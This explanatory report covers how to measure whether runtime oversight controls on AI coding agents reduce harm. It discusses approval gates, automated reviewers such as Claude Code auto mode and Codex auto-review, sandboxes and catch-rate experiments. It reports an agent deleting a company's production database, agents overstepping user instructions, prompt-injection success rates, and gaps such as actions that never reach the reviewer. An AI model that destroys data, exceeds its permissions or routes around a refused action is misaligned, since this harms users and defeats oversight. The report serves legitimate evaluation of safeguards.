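# Testing whether oversight controls on deployed AI agents reduce harm

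## What oversight controls do and what counts as reducing harm

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands on a computer or sending email. It acts by itself, often dozens of times in one session (one continuous piece of work for a user), whereas a chatbot's bad advice still needs a person to act on it. Companies that deploy agents therefore add runtime controls, which are safeguards that act while the agent is working, as opposed to training or testing before release. A control may ask a person to approve a risky step, block the step, or only record it for someone to read later.

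Few people doubt that agents need controls of some kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists immature safety practices among the causes of recent incidents with agents. The open question is whether a particular control, in live use, leaves people with less harm than they would have suffered without it. Health services researchers have long faced the same question about hospital alerts and checklists, and they developed most of the methods for answering it.

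### One deletion and the controls in its way

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took a single call to the hosting company's interface and led to a 30-hour outage. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token that the company had not realised would allow this. The article cautions that part of the account rests on the chatbot's own explanation. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

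In a smaller version of the same accident, a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent decides that the quickest fix is to delete a table of customer records.

The command may first run into a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can touch. If the customer database is outside the sandbox, the command fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes sandboxing as an effective way to limit harm, but says it also limits the work an agent can do. For example, an agent whose job is to reorganise the customer database needs access to it.

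Permission rules allow or forbid commands according to their form. *Auto-review*, a page in OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, advises allowing precise commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and avoiding rules that allow everything beginning with "python". A rule that broad would also allow a Python script that deletes the table.

If no rule determines whether the action can run, it may go to an approval gate, which holds it until a person or another model allows or refuses it. When a person decides, the developer sees the proposed command and clicks yes or no. Codex can use a model instead. When the agent asks to do something that its sandbox forbids, a separate reviewer agent receives a compact transcript of the session and the exact request, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning, and returns a decision with its reasons. OpenAI designed this reviewer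 to block, among other things, destructive actions that carry a significant risk of irreversible damage, including the deletion. If the reviewer approves, the command runs. If it refuses, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

Last, a monitor may read the record of the session afterwards. A monitor is a model or rule that scores an agent's actions for risk and may flag, block or report them. One that runs an hour later cannot save the table, but it can still shorten the outage or prompt the company to cancel a dangerous access token before the next session.

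These controls are layered, so the effect of each depends on the others. An approval gate adds little protection when the sandbox is already very restrictive. OpenAI describes automated review as a change of reviewer that grants the agent no new permissions, so the natural test is whether it does better than a person answering the same prompts. Comparing it with no review at all would measure a different effect.

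### Harm with the control and harm without it

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight and propose judging its effectiveness by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, use "risk mitigation" in nearly the same sense, for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. They exclude measures that only transfer the risk, so insurance against lost data would not count. Separate backups would count because they make each deletion less severe, even though they don't prevent deletions. Blocking a command would count only if it led to less harm.

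Whether a control reduces harm depends on what it is compared with. In standard statistical notation, Y(1) is the harm that would occur in a session with the control in place, and Y(0) is the harm that would occur without it, or with some stated alternative. Y can be the number of serious incidents, hours of work lost, or money lost, as long as Y(1) and Y(0) use the same measure. The causal effect of the control in that session is Y(1) − Y(0), which is negative if the control reduced harm. A company with many sessions wants the average effect over all of them, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

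Nobody can observe that difference for a single session. Suppose the gate was on and the developer refused the deletion. Then Y(1) is zero, but Y(0) is unknown because it depends on whether the command would have deleted the table and whether anyone had a backup. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Running the session again with the gate off does not fully solve the problem, because the agent may choose different actions the second time and the developer now knows what to expect.

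Researchers therefore compare average harm across different sessions, some with the control and some without. This comparison can be confounded, meaning that the two groups also differ in something else that affects harm. Suppose that without an approval gate, work on live systems causes 40 serious incidents per 10,000 sessions and work on prototypes causes 4. The gate halves these rates to 20 and 2. But teams mostly switch the gate on for live systems, so live work makes up 80% of the sessions with the gate and only 20% of those without it. The average is then 16.4 incidents per 10,000 sessions with the gate and 11.2 without it. Comparing only these averages would make the gate appear to increase incidents by nearly half, even though it halves them for both kinds of work.

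The arithmetic behind the mistake is general:

E[Y | control] − E[Y | no control] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | control] + (E[Y(0) | control] − E[Y(0) | no control])

The left side is the difference that an analyst observes. The first term on the right is the true effect in the sessions that had the control, and the bracket is the difference in harm that the two groups would have shown if no session had had it. In the example, the true effect is −16.4 and the bracket is 32.8 − 11.2 = 21.6, which add up to the misleading +5.2. Confounding can also make a control look better than it is. For example, careful teams may be more likely to turn approvals on and also to keep better backups, which would reduce harm even without approvals. In either case, an analyst can't measure the bracket directly from the records, because no one observed the gated sessions running without the gate. Much of evaluation is finding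 comparisons in which the bracket is close to zero.

### From a dangerous action to a prevented loss

A control prevents a loss only if the agent proposes a damaging action, the action reaches the control, the control or the person behind it recognises the danger and stops the action, and the agent does not then reach the same result by another route. A catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a control stops, measures recognition and stopping. Experiments that plant dangerous actions directly in front of a control do not test whether the agent would propose such actions, whether they would reach the control, or whether the agent would find another route after being stopped.

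It is easy to overlook whether an action reaches the control at all. The Codex reviewer evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary, so if the customer table is inside the area where the agent may write, no one reviews its deletion. The PocketOS token illustrates a similar problem, since a company that does not know what a credential permits can hardly control its use.

Dangerous actions can be hard to recognise, since the command that deletes a table looks much the same on a scratch copy as on the live system. Human reviewers also tend towards automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues describe as placing more trust in the system than is warranted. OpenAI says its automated reviewer can also make mistakes, especially in adversarial or unusual contexts. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer must both understand that action is necessary and have the control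 to carry it out, and they warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. A person who receives an alert about a deletion that takes nine seconds is in roughly that position, because the deletion may finish before they can stop it.

Blocking one harmful action can also lead to the same harm by another route. After a refusal, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. The agent may not follow that instruction, but Codex also aborts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. The user can also bring about the refused outcome. Codex lets a user approve one retry of a refused action, though the reviewer considers it again and may still refuse, and the gate doesn't prevent a developer from typing the deletion by hand.

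An estimate of a control's effect should include the harm it causes as well as the harm it prevents. A gate may delay an urgent repair while customers cannot use the service. A reviewer may wrongly block a security update. A user who tires of approval prompts may switch them off by giving the agent full access, which also removes the sandbox and makes the session more dangerous than if the company had never added the prompts.

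An invented example shows how much a catch rate can leave out. A company runs 10,000 sessions, and in 50 of them the agent proposes one dangerous deletion. The company's approval gate stops 95% of the dangerous actions put before it, both in testing and in live use. One in five of the dangerous deletions would cause a serious loss. The rest would affect only scratch copies, or tables that the team could restore within minutes.

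| Step in the chain | Dangerous deletions remaining, per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes the deletion | 50 |
| The deletion reaches the gate | 20 |
| The gate stops it | 19 |
| Neither agent nor user gets the same result another way | 10 |
| The deletion would have caused a serious loss | 2 |

Without the gate, the company would have had 10 serious losses, one fifth of 50. The gate prevents 2 of them, but suppose it also causes one by holding up a repair during an outage. The company then has 9 serious losses instead of 10, so a gate with a 95% catch rate has reduced serious harm by 10%. In the notation above, the average of Y(1) − Y(0) is −1 per 10,000 sessions.

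In this example, sending more deletions through the gate would also prevent more losses than improving the reviewer. A perfect reviewer, stopping 20 deletions instead of 19, would prevent about a tenth of one further loss. Sending all 50 deletions through the existing gate would prevent 5 losses instead of 2, other steps being equal, though the extra prompts would add delay. If every dangerous action passed through the gate, agents and users accepted every refusal, and no one kept backups, the catch rate would come close to the reduction in harm, before subtracting the harm that the gate causes. Only data from a company's own deployment can show which situation it is in.

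### How little evidence there is

Little published evidence would help fill in such a table for a real product. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues name limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers. They add that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that better assessments would need more access to data on live deployment. The earlier *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies develop and release models so fast that researchers struggle to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data, which partly explains why the evidence is limited. It also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their own risk management, few of which systematically checked whether the controls they documented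 corresponded to real-world outcomes.

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources on AI-assisted coding, published between January 2022 and September 2026. It recorded 272 instances in which a source discussed a particular type of safeguard. In 149 of these the source only recommended the safeguard, in 85 it described the safeguard in use, and in the remaining 38 (14%) someone had evaluated it. Of those evaluations, 16 found a benefit, 8 had mixed results, 4 found that the safeguard failed or left the problem in place, and 10 gave no separate result for the safeguard.

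Even the 14% overstates how much is known about runtime controls. The review defines a safeguard as a control on generated code, and 22 of the 38 evaluations concern testing pipelines, which check the code that an agent writes and need not restrain the agent while it works. Another 15 concern human review, of which 8 found a benefit, and one concerns sandboxing. Several of the favourable results are for a whole tool that includes the safeguard, so they cannot isolate the safeguard's contribution. In one of the failures, generated code passed its functional tests but still contained security problems. The review shows that people recommend safeguards far more often than they test them, not that safeguards fail. A benefit in these evaluations could mean an improvement in whatever the evaluators chose to measure, which was not necessarily harm.

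### What European law requires

Human oversight is set to become a legal duty in the European Union for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many uses in employment, education and access to essential services. An agent that screens job applicants may well fall into this category, but a coding agent does not qualify merely because it can delete a table. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Among other things, the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to stop the system safely.

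The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed it by amending the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside products that already fall under EU product safety law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, but it does not require proof that oversight reduces harm. It sets no outcome to measure and no comparison to make, although a regulator might try to read a requirement for proof into the word "effectively". For example, providers must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but an overseer who is aware of it can still approve a harmful deletion. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's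 focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

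## Experiments that plant dangerous actions

Much of the published evidence on runtime controls comes from experiments in which a researcher inserts an action known to be dangerous, makes sure it can't do any damage, and records whether the control stops it. For example, the researcher might show a developer a request to delete the customer table when the agent had proposed running a test. If the developer approves the request, either the test runs or nothing does.

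Researchers plant dangerous actions because real ones are scarce. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early evaluation that had only 52 real cases of the agent overstepping what a user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Researchers can plant a thousand cases and know the right answer for each.

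These experiments measure a control's catch rate, the share of planted dangerous actions it catches, not how much harm it prevents. The researcher decides how often the dangerous actions occur and presents them directly to the control, and nobody is harmed whether or not they are caught. The catch rate is therefore at best a surrogate outcome, a more common event measured in place of the harm that matters.

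Deciding which actions are dangerous requires judgement. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), reviewers agreed only moderately on the risk of 125 agent actions. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experimenters can avoid disputed cases by planting only blatantly dangerous actions, but then the catch rate applies only to actions of that kind.

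### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous.

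The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers refused and how many only the classifier blocked, so readers can calculate by subtraction how many both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
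| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so the gap of 75 percentage points did not arise because one had an easier set, and it is far too large to be chance. The table also suggests that having testers review the commands the classifier allowed would have added little. Testers refused 6 of those 116 commands, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. But a person who saw only the few prompts that a classifier passed on might pay more attention, and the experiment did not test this.

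Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If the testers shared a few dozen, the classifier's 89% is based on only a few dozen judgements, although the human figure is still based on 1,053 people.

The testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they have seen so many, probably explains at least part of the drop. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people. Someone who clicks quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner, and may have been careless from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the moment of the swap. A cleaner design would draw the dangerous command's position at random before the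 session and keep every tester working until they reached it.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* offers a rough check using data from a browser game. It analyses about 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Quick clickers get through more commands, so the developer grouped plays by the number completed to reduce the distortion this causes. In every group, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands and then more towards the end. The later rise is consistent with fatigue, but the developer notes that players may have rushed as time ran out.

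### From paid testers to developers at work

The testers were not working in their own codebases, and it is hard to know in which direction this biased the result. A tester has no customers to lose and may not know which database matters. But people who know they are being evaluated may read more carefully than usual.

Approval rates from live use don't show whether people review permission prompts carefully. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts and suspects that many of them click by reflex, but a perfectly careful person would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is more telling because it shows that they do object to some of what they see.

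*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of real accidents in which agents damaged files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt had not made the command's effect clear (some reports involve both). Weak review is therefore not limited to paid testers. But the reports leave out cases where a user refused a command and nothing happened, so they cannot be used to calculate a catch rate.

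The comparison is with people who, on average, pay little attention. In its earlier account of the classifier, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and warned against using it to replace such review on high-stakes infrastructure. The August results do not contradict that assessment.

A catch rate also doesn't measure how many safe actions a control blocks. A gate that refused everything would catch 100% of planted dangerous actions. In the scalex.dev game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Anthropic measured wrongful blocks separately, on 10,000 real actions by its own employees, and found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

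Anthropic was testing its own product. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, but Anthropic wrote the classifier's rules and decided which results to publish. Even a company acting in good faith can easily test the dangers it has already thought about and miss the others.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested other dangers in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, giving Claude Code 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear target or scope. They examined the 253 resulting actions that changed something, and found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones. More than a third of the 253 actions never reached auto mode's classifier, because it does not review edits to files inside the project. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

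Ji and colleagues think their result differs from Anthropic's because the workloads differ, and they don't see the two as contradictory. That seems right, because a catch rate means very little without knowing the test set. Across its versions, the classifier has missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data, 7% of attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research (down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it), 11% of the commands shown to testers, 17% of real oversteps by agents and 81% of deliberately ambiguous cases.

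### What an arm without a control adds

Both arms of the 1,053-tester experiment had a reviewer, so the experiment compared one reviewer with another. An arm without a reviewer would have been uninformative, because every planted command would have gone through. Such an arm is useful when the researcher plants the hazard earlier, in the files or web pages the agent works with, and lets the agent decide what to do.

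For a test reported in its August article, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents by prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in content that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With permission checks off, Anthropic's models already resisted nearly every attack, and only 0.09% succeeded on average. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded, but auto mode could reduce the success rate by at most 0.09 percentage points.

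When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automated review. The rate with review was higher than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's controls lowered the rate by much more, about 13 points. That reduction reflects the sandbox as well as the reviewer, because full access removes both. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of the companies', so the rates may not apply to the products as people use them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that constant approval prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

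An independent benchmark has since included an arm without approval. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 682 tasks in which carrying out a legitimate request naively would cause harm, such as leaking a password. Agents caused the harm in 19.7% of tasks without any approver and in 14.8% with auto mode, about a quarter less often. In another 102 tasks, an innocent-looking command would run a script or other tool that contained the harm. The rates there were 71.6% without an approver and 62.7% with auto mode. For example, auto mode allowed a database migration that the user had requested, but the migration also dropped three tables, which the text of the command did not reveal.

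These reductions are much smaller than one might expect from an 89% catch rate, but they are only rough estimates of auto mode's effect. Wu and colleagues replaced Anthropic's classifier with an OpenAI model. They also ran auto mode inside Claude Code, while the agent without approval ran in the benchmark's own, simpler setup, so some of the difference may come from the surrounding software. Each system attempted each task only once.

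The additional arm also showed that the agent finished fewer of the 682 tasks without harm under auto mode (44.0%) than with no approver (57.4%). YoloFS, a system that shows the agent its file changes after each command and lets it undo them, had a slightly higher rate of harm than no approver, 21.2% against 19.7%. That difference is only about ten tasks and could be chance, but Wu and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the fact that undoing a command cannot take back a password already sent.

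### Seven denials in 10,000 actions

OpenAI tested the Codex reviewer on real and synthetic cases, which support different conclusions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox in a sample from OpenAI's own sessions in March 2026. They compared its decisions with requests that users had approved, so the figure mainly shows how rarely the reviewer blocks work that people would allow.

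Real traffic contained too few dangers to test the reviewer's catch rate, so the team used synthetic and existing test cases:

| Test cases | Share the reviewer caught |
|---|---|
| Agent exceeds its instructions, for instance by weakening security or doing something irreversible | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running an attacker's code, leaking secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

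The 99.3% figure covers only those kinds of attack. Across all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, it falls to 90.2%, though OpenAI says most of the missed cases were not serious enough to block. In the 96.1% figure, a case counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in the sequence, even if that action is not the harmful one.

OpenAI does not know how many dangerous actions occurred in its live traffic, and they may have been subtler than the synthetic ones. The two sets of figures therefore don't show that its reviewer catches over 90% of the dangerous actions in live traffic.

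Its illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions makes the problem concrete. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer saw 720, approved 713 and denied 7. Suppose that D of the 720 were dangerous, that the reviewer catches 90.3% of dangerous actions, and that it wrongly denies a share f of the safe ones. The expected number of denials is then

0.903 × D + f × (720 − D).

Seven denials would be expected if no actions were dangerous and the false-denial rate were about 1%. They are also consistent with four dangerous actions and a rate of about 0.5%, or with eight dangerous actions and no false denials. The count alone doesn't show whether the reviewer stopped seven dangerous actions or interrupted seven people needlessly.

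The agent's behavior after the denials also does not establish whether they prevented damage. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, but such a route may exist even when the original action is harmless. After three, it stopped and asked the user, who could still approve the action. Some of the 713 approved actions may also have been dangerous.

To learn what a denied action would have done, someone has to investigate it or run it where it can do no damage. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a model a short report of the effects, and restores the earlier state if the model refuses. On the 682 tasks, it cut harmful outcomes to 6.7%. Caper can undo changes inside the copy but not a message sent to an outside service, so it has to keep the copy off the network.

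### Rules written in advance and better approval screens

If people are poor at answering permission prompts, letting them decide beforehand what to allow may help. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated personal assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

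One group of participants approved or denied every action. In another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

Participants with rules blocked the least overreach (39.6%), compared with 53.9% for those with automated review and 59.6% for those who approved each action. After adjustment, the rules group was 20.1 percentage points below per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 below automated review (3.2 to 25.8), though only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants mostly used the rules to put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and of the 148 overreach actions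 that went ahead under rules, they had approved 133 when asked.

Fatigue does not easily explain this, because the rule-writers saw fewer prompts than the per-action group (about 11 on average, against 18) but approved more of the overreach they were asked about (67%, against 40%). However, the two groups were not asked about quite the same actions. A rule-writer who had already chosen "never" for private data saw no prompt about it, which removed some of the easiest refusals from the rule-writers' figures.

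In Yan's comparison, the model recognized all seven overreach actions and referred them to people, who then approved 46% of them. An automated reviewer with the power to refuse might have blocked far more, so the comparison does not show that automated review is weaker than human review.

The assignment was also not entirely random, because Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group alone after the first round. But the 94 participants who remained from the randomised round show a similar gap of 25.0 points between rules and per-action approval. A more basic limit is that overreach may not cause harm. The overreach that people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

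Another remedy is to improve the prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so an ordinary prompt gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

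Eighty volunteers were split evenly among four screens, and each made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious proposals. The group with a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. The approval rate was 43.3% when the screen also gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The last screen contained the same facts as the log but combined them into a statement of the consequence, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The group using it approved 24.2%.

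Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the consequence statement helped beyond that, because its adjusted advantage over the log was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People also took longer to decide with the consequence statement than with the conventional prompt (a median of 33 seconds versus 16) and approved fewer legitimate actions (85.8% versus 91.7%). Someone facing hundreds of prompts a day may not spend half a minute on each.

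### When danger is rare and nobody expects it

Participants in these studies saw far more dangerous actions than they would at work, and in some studies they were looking for them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tried to keep participants from looking for attacks by not presenting the exercise as a security test. Its 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack.

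| Study | How common the danger was | What participants expected | Share of dangers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| scalex.dev | About 34% of commands | A warning that some commands were threats | About 66% |
| Yan, per-action approval | 7 of 18 actions | To supervise a new assistant | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Half of proposals | To approve or deny an agent's actions | 45.0% |
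| Anthropic | One prompt per session | An evaluation of unstated behaviour | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues | An attack built into the task | An ordinary task | 8.6% of people noticed |

People caught much less when they were not looking for danger. But the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and kinds of danger, so the table cannot isolate the effect of expectation or rarity. The visibility of the danger clearly matters too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily identified defects that made a check fail, but often missed silent ones while remaining confident in their work. In the scalex.dev game, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands and 64.7% of requests to run a familiar-looking script that sent data to an outside server.

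Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend experiments that vary how often violations occur. If they are right, developers at work could catch an even smaller share of dangerous prompts than the 13.6% caught in Anthropic's test, because they may go weeks without seeing one.

Rarity creates a different problem for a classifier, because nearly everything it blocks can be harmless. Anthropic's early figures show 83% of dangerous actions caught and 0.4% of safe ones blocked. At those rates, if one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would block about 40 safe actions for every 10,000 it reviewed, and usually the dangerous one. Anthropic says that the agent usually needs only one retry after a false block.

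## Choosing what to compare when people work around a control

The effect of an approval gate in live use depends on how many people keep it on. A paid tester can only approve or refuse a permission prompt, but a developer at work has other options, such as telling the agent never to ask again or starting it with every check switched off. A researcher therefore has to decide before the study how to count people who turn the gate off.

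### What a complete question contains

"Does the control work?" has no answer until someone specifies which people it covers, which version of the control they get, what the alternative is, which harm counts, and over what period. Here are two complete questions about the same coding agent:

- Among developers at one company who use the agent on live systems, how would the number of serious data losses per 10,000 sessions over six months change if sessions started with version 3 of the automated reviewer instead of manual approval prompts?
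- Among the same developers, how would the number of serious data losses per 10,000 sessions over six months change if sessions started with version 3 of the automated reviewer instead of no review?

The answers can have opposite signs. Suppose the company has two teams with these (invented) rates of serious loss per 10,000 sessions:

| Team | Manual approval | Automated review | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
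| Careful | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Hurried | 11 | 7 | 12 |

For the careful team, automated review leads to 5 fewer losses than no review but 3 more than manual approval. The two comparisons are linked by simple arithmetic:

(automated − none) = (automated − manual) + (manual − none)

−5 = 3 + (−8)

The signs differ because the careful team prevents 8 losses by reading prompts itself, while automated review prevents only 5. For the hurried team, automated review prevents more losses than either alternative. If the teams run equal numbers of sessions, the average effect of replacing manual approval with automated review is −0.5, which is not the effect for either team.

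"No review" also needs a definition, since full access in Codex removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* notes that a health programme delivered over the internet is usually only the main part of the treatment, and that researchers have to describe everything else each group receives. For an agent, that includes the sandbox, the permission rules, the backups and any human review left in the automated arm. Claude Code, for example, goes back to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

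Statisticians call a fully specified target of this kind an estimand. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* lists five attributes that usually define one: the population, the treatments compared, the outcome, the summary measure, and the handling of "intercurrent events". An intercurrent event happens after the study starts and changes what the outcome means, as when a patient stops taking a drug or a developer switches off the gate. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a widely used guideline for reporting medical trials, notes concerns that the exact questions behind trials are often unclear, although the guideline's developers did not agree to include estimands in it.

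The summary measure can matter as much as the comparison. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (packages of code changes). These customers chose auto mode, so auto mode may not have caused the whole increase. If a control cut losses per pull request by 10% but also led to 25% more pull requests, total losses would rise by 12.5% (0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125). A researcher should decide beforehand whether to count losses per unit of work or per developer per month.

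### Ideal conditions and ordinary ones

A trial can show whether a control can reduce harm when everyone uses it as intended, or whether it does reduce harm when people use it as they normally would. Health researchers call the first kind of trial explanatory and the second pragmatic, though most trials fall somewhere in between. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) gives researchers a way to check that a trial's design fits its purpose. They score the design from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic) on each of nine domains. The tool responds to an old complaint that researchers who want to inform everyday decisions tend to design explanatory trials by default.

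Norton, Loudon and colleagues (2021), in *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent*, adapted the tool for trials that try to change how health professionals work. Their version is closer to an approval gate, which also works largely through the behaviour of a professional. Applied to a gate, the most relevant domains look like this:

| Domain | Very explanatory (1) | Very pragmatic (5) |
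|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Only developers who read prompts carefully during a trial week | Everyone who would get the gate in a normal rollout |
| Setting | One security-minded team | The full range of teams that would use the gate |
| Flexibility of use | No allow-rules or changes of mode, and reminders for people who approve too quickly | The settings and encouragement that people would normally have |
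| Follow-up | An interview after every session | Incident and backup records that the company already keeps |
| Primary outcome | Share of planted commands refused | Data lost or hours of outage |
| Analysis | Only people who kept the gate on | Everyone, in the group to which chance assigned them |

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is near the explanatory end on eligibility, setting and outcome. A low score only means that the trial resembles ordinary use less closely, which isn't a fault in itself. The tool also does not assess whether the comparison is biased, so a badly confounded study could score 5 on nearly everything.

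Flexibility of use combines two of the original domains. One concerns the people who deliver a treatment, which for a gate means the administrators who configure it. The other concerns adherence, or how hard the researchers push participants to stick to the treatment. Loudon and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that withdraws patients who take less than 90% of their medication. Similarly, if a gate trial removed developers for adding allow-rules, its result would apply only to a company prepared to prevent such rules.

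The original version of the tool, by Loudon and colleagues, scores the primary outcome on its relevance to patients, while Norton and colleagues' version scores it on its importance to professionals. The original criterion seems better for an approval gate, because developers may care most about interruptions, but the people who lose their records are often customers who never see an approval prompt.

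When a pragmatic trial finds no benefit, the reviewer may have missed the dangerous actions, or the developers may have switched the reviewer off. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they record each session's settings, which most agents could log without disrupting anyone's work.

### What people do with permission prompts

Bypassing is common enough to affect any such trial. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent in practice. The wording leaves unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of users had made most of the gate irrelevant for shell commands.

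Sixty-two percent of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but this includes people who only stopped the prompts for one harmless command. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Because this figure counts sessions rather than users, a few heavy users could account for much of it.

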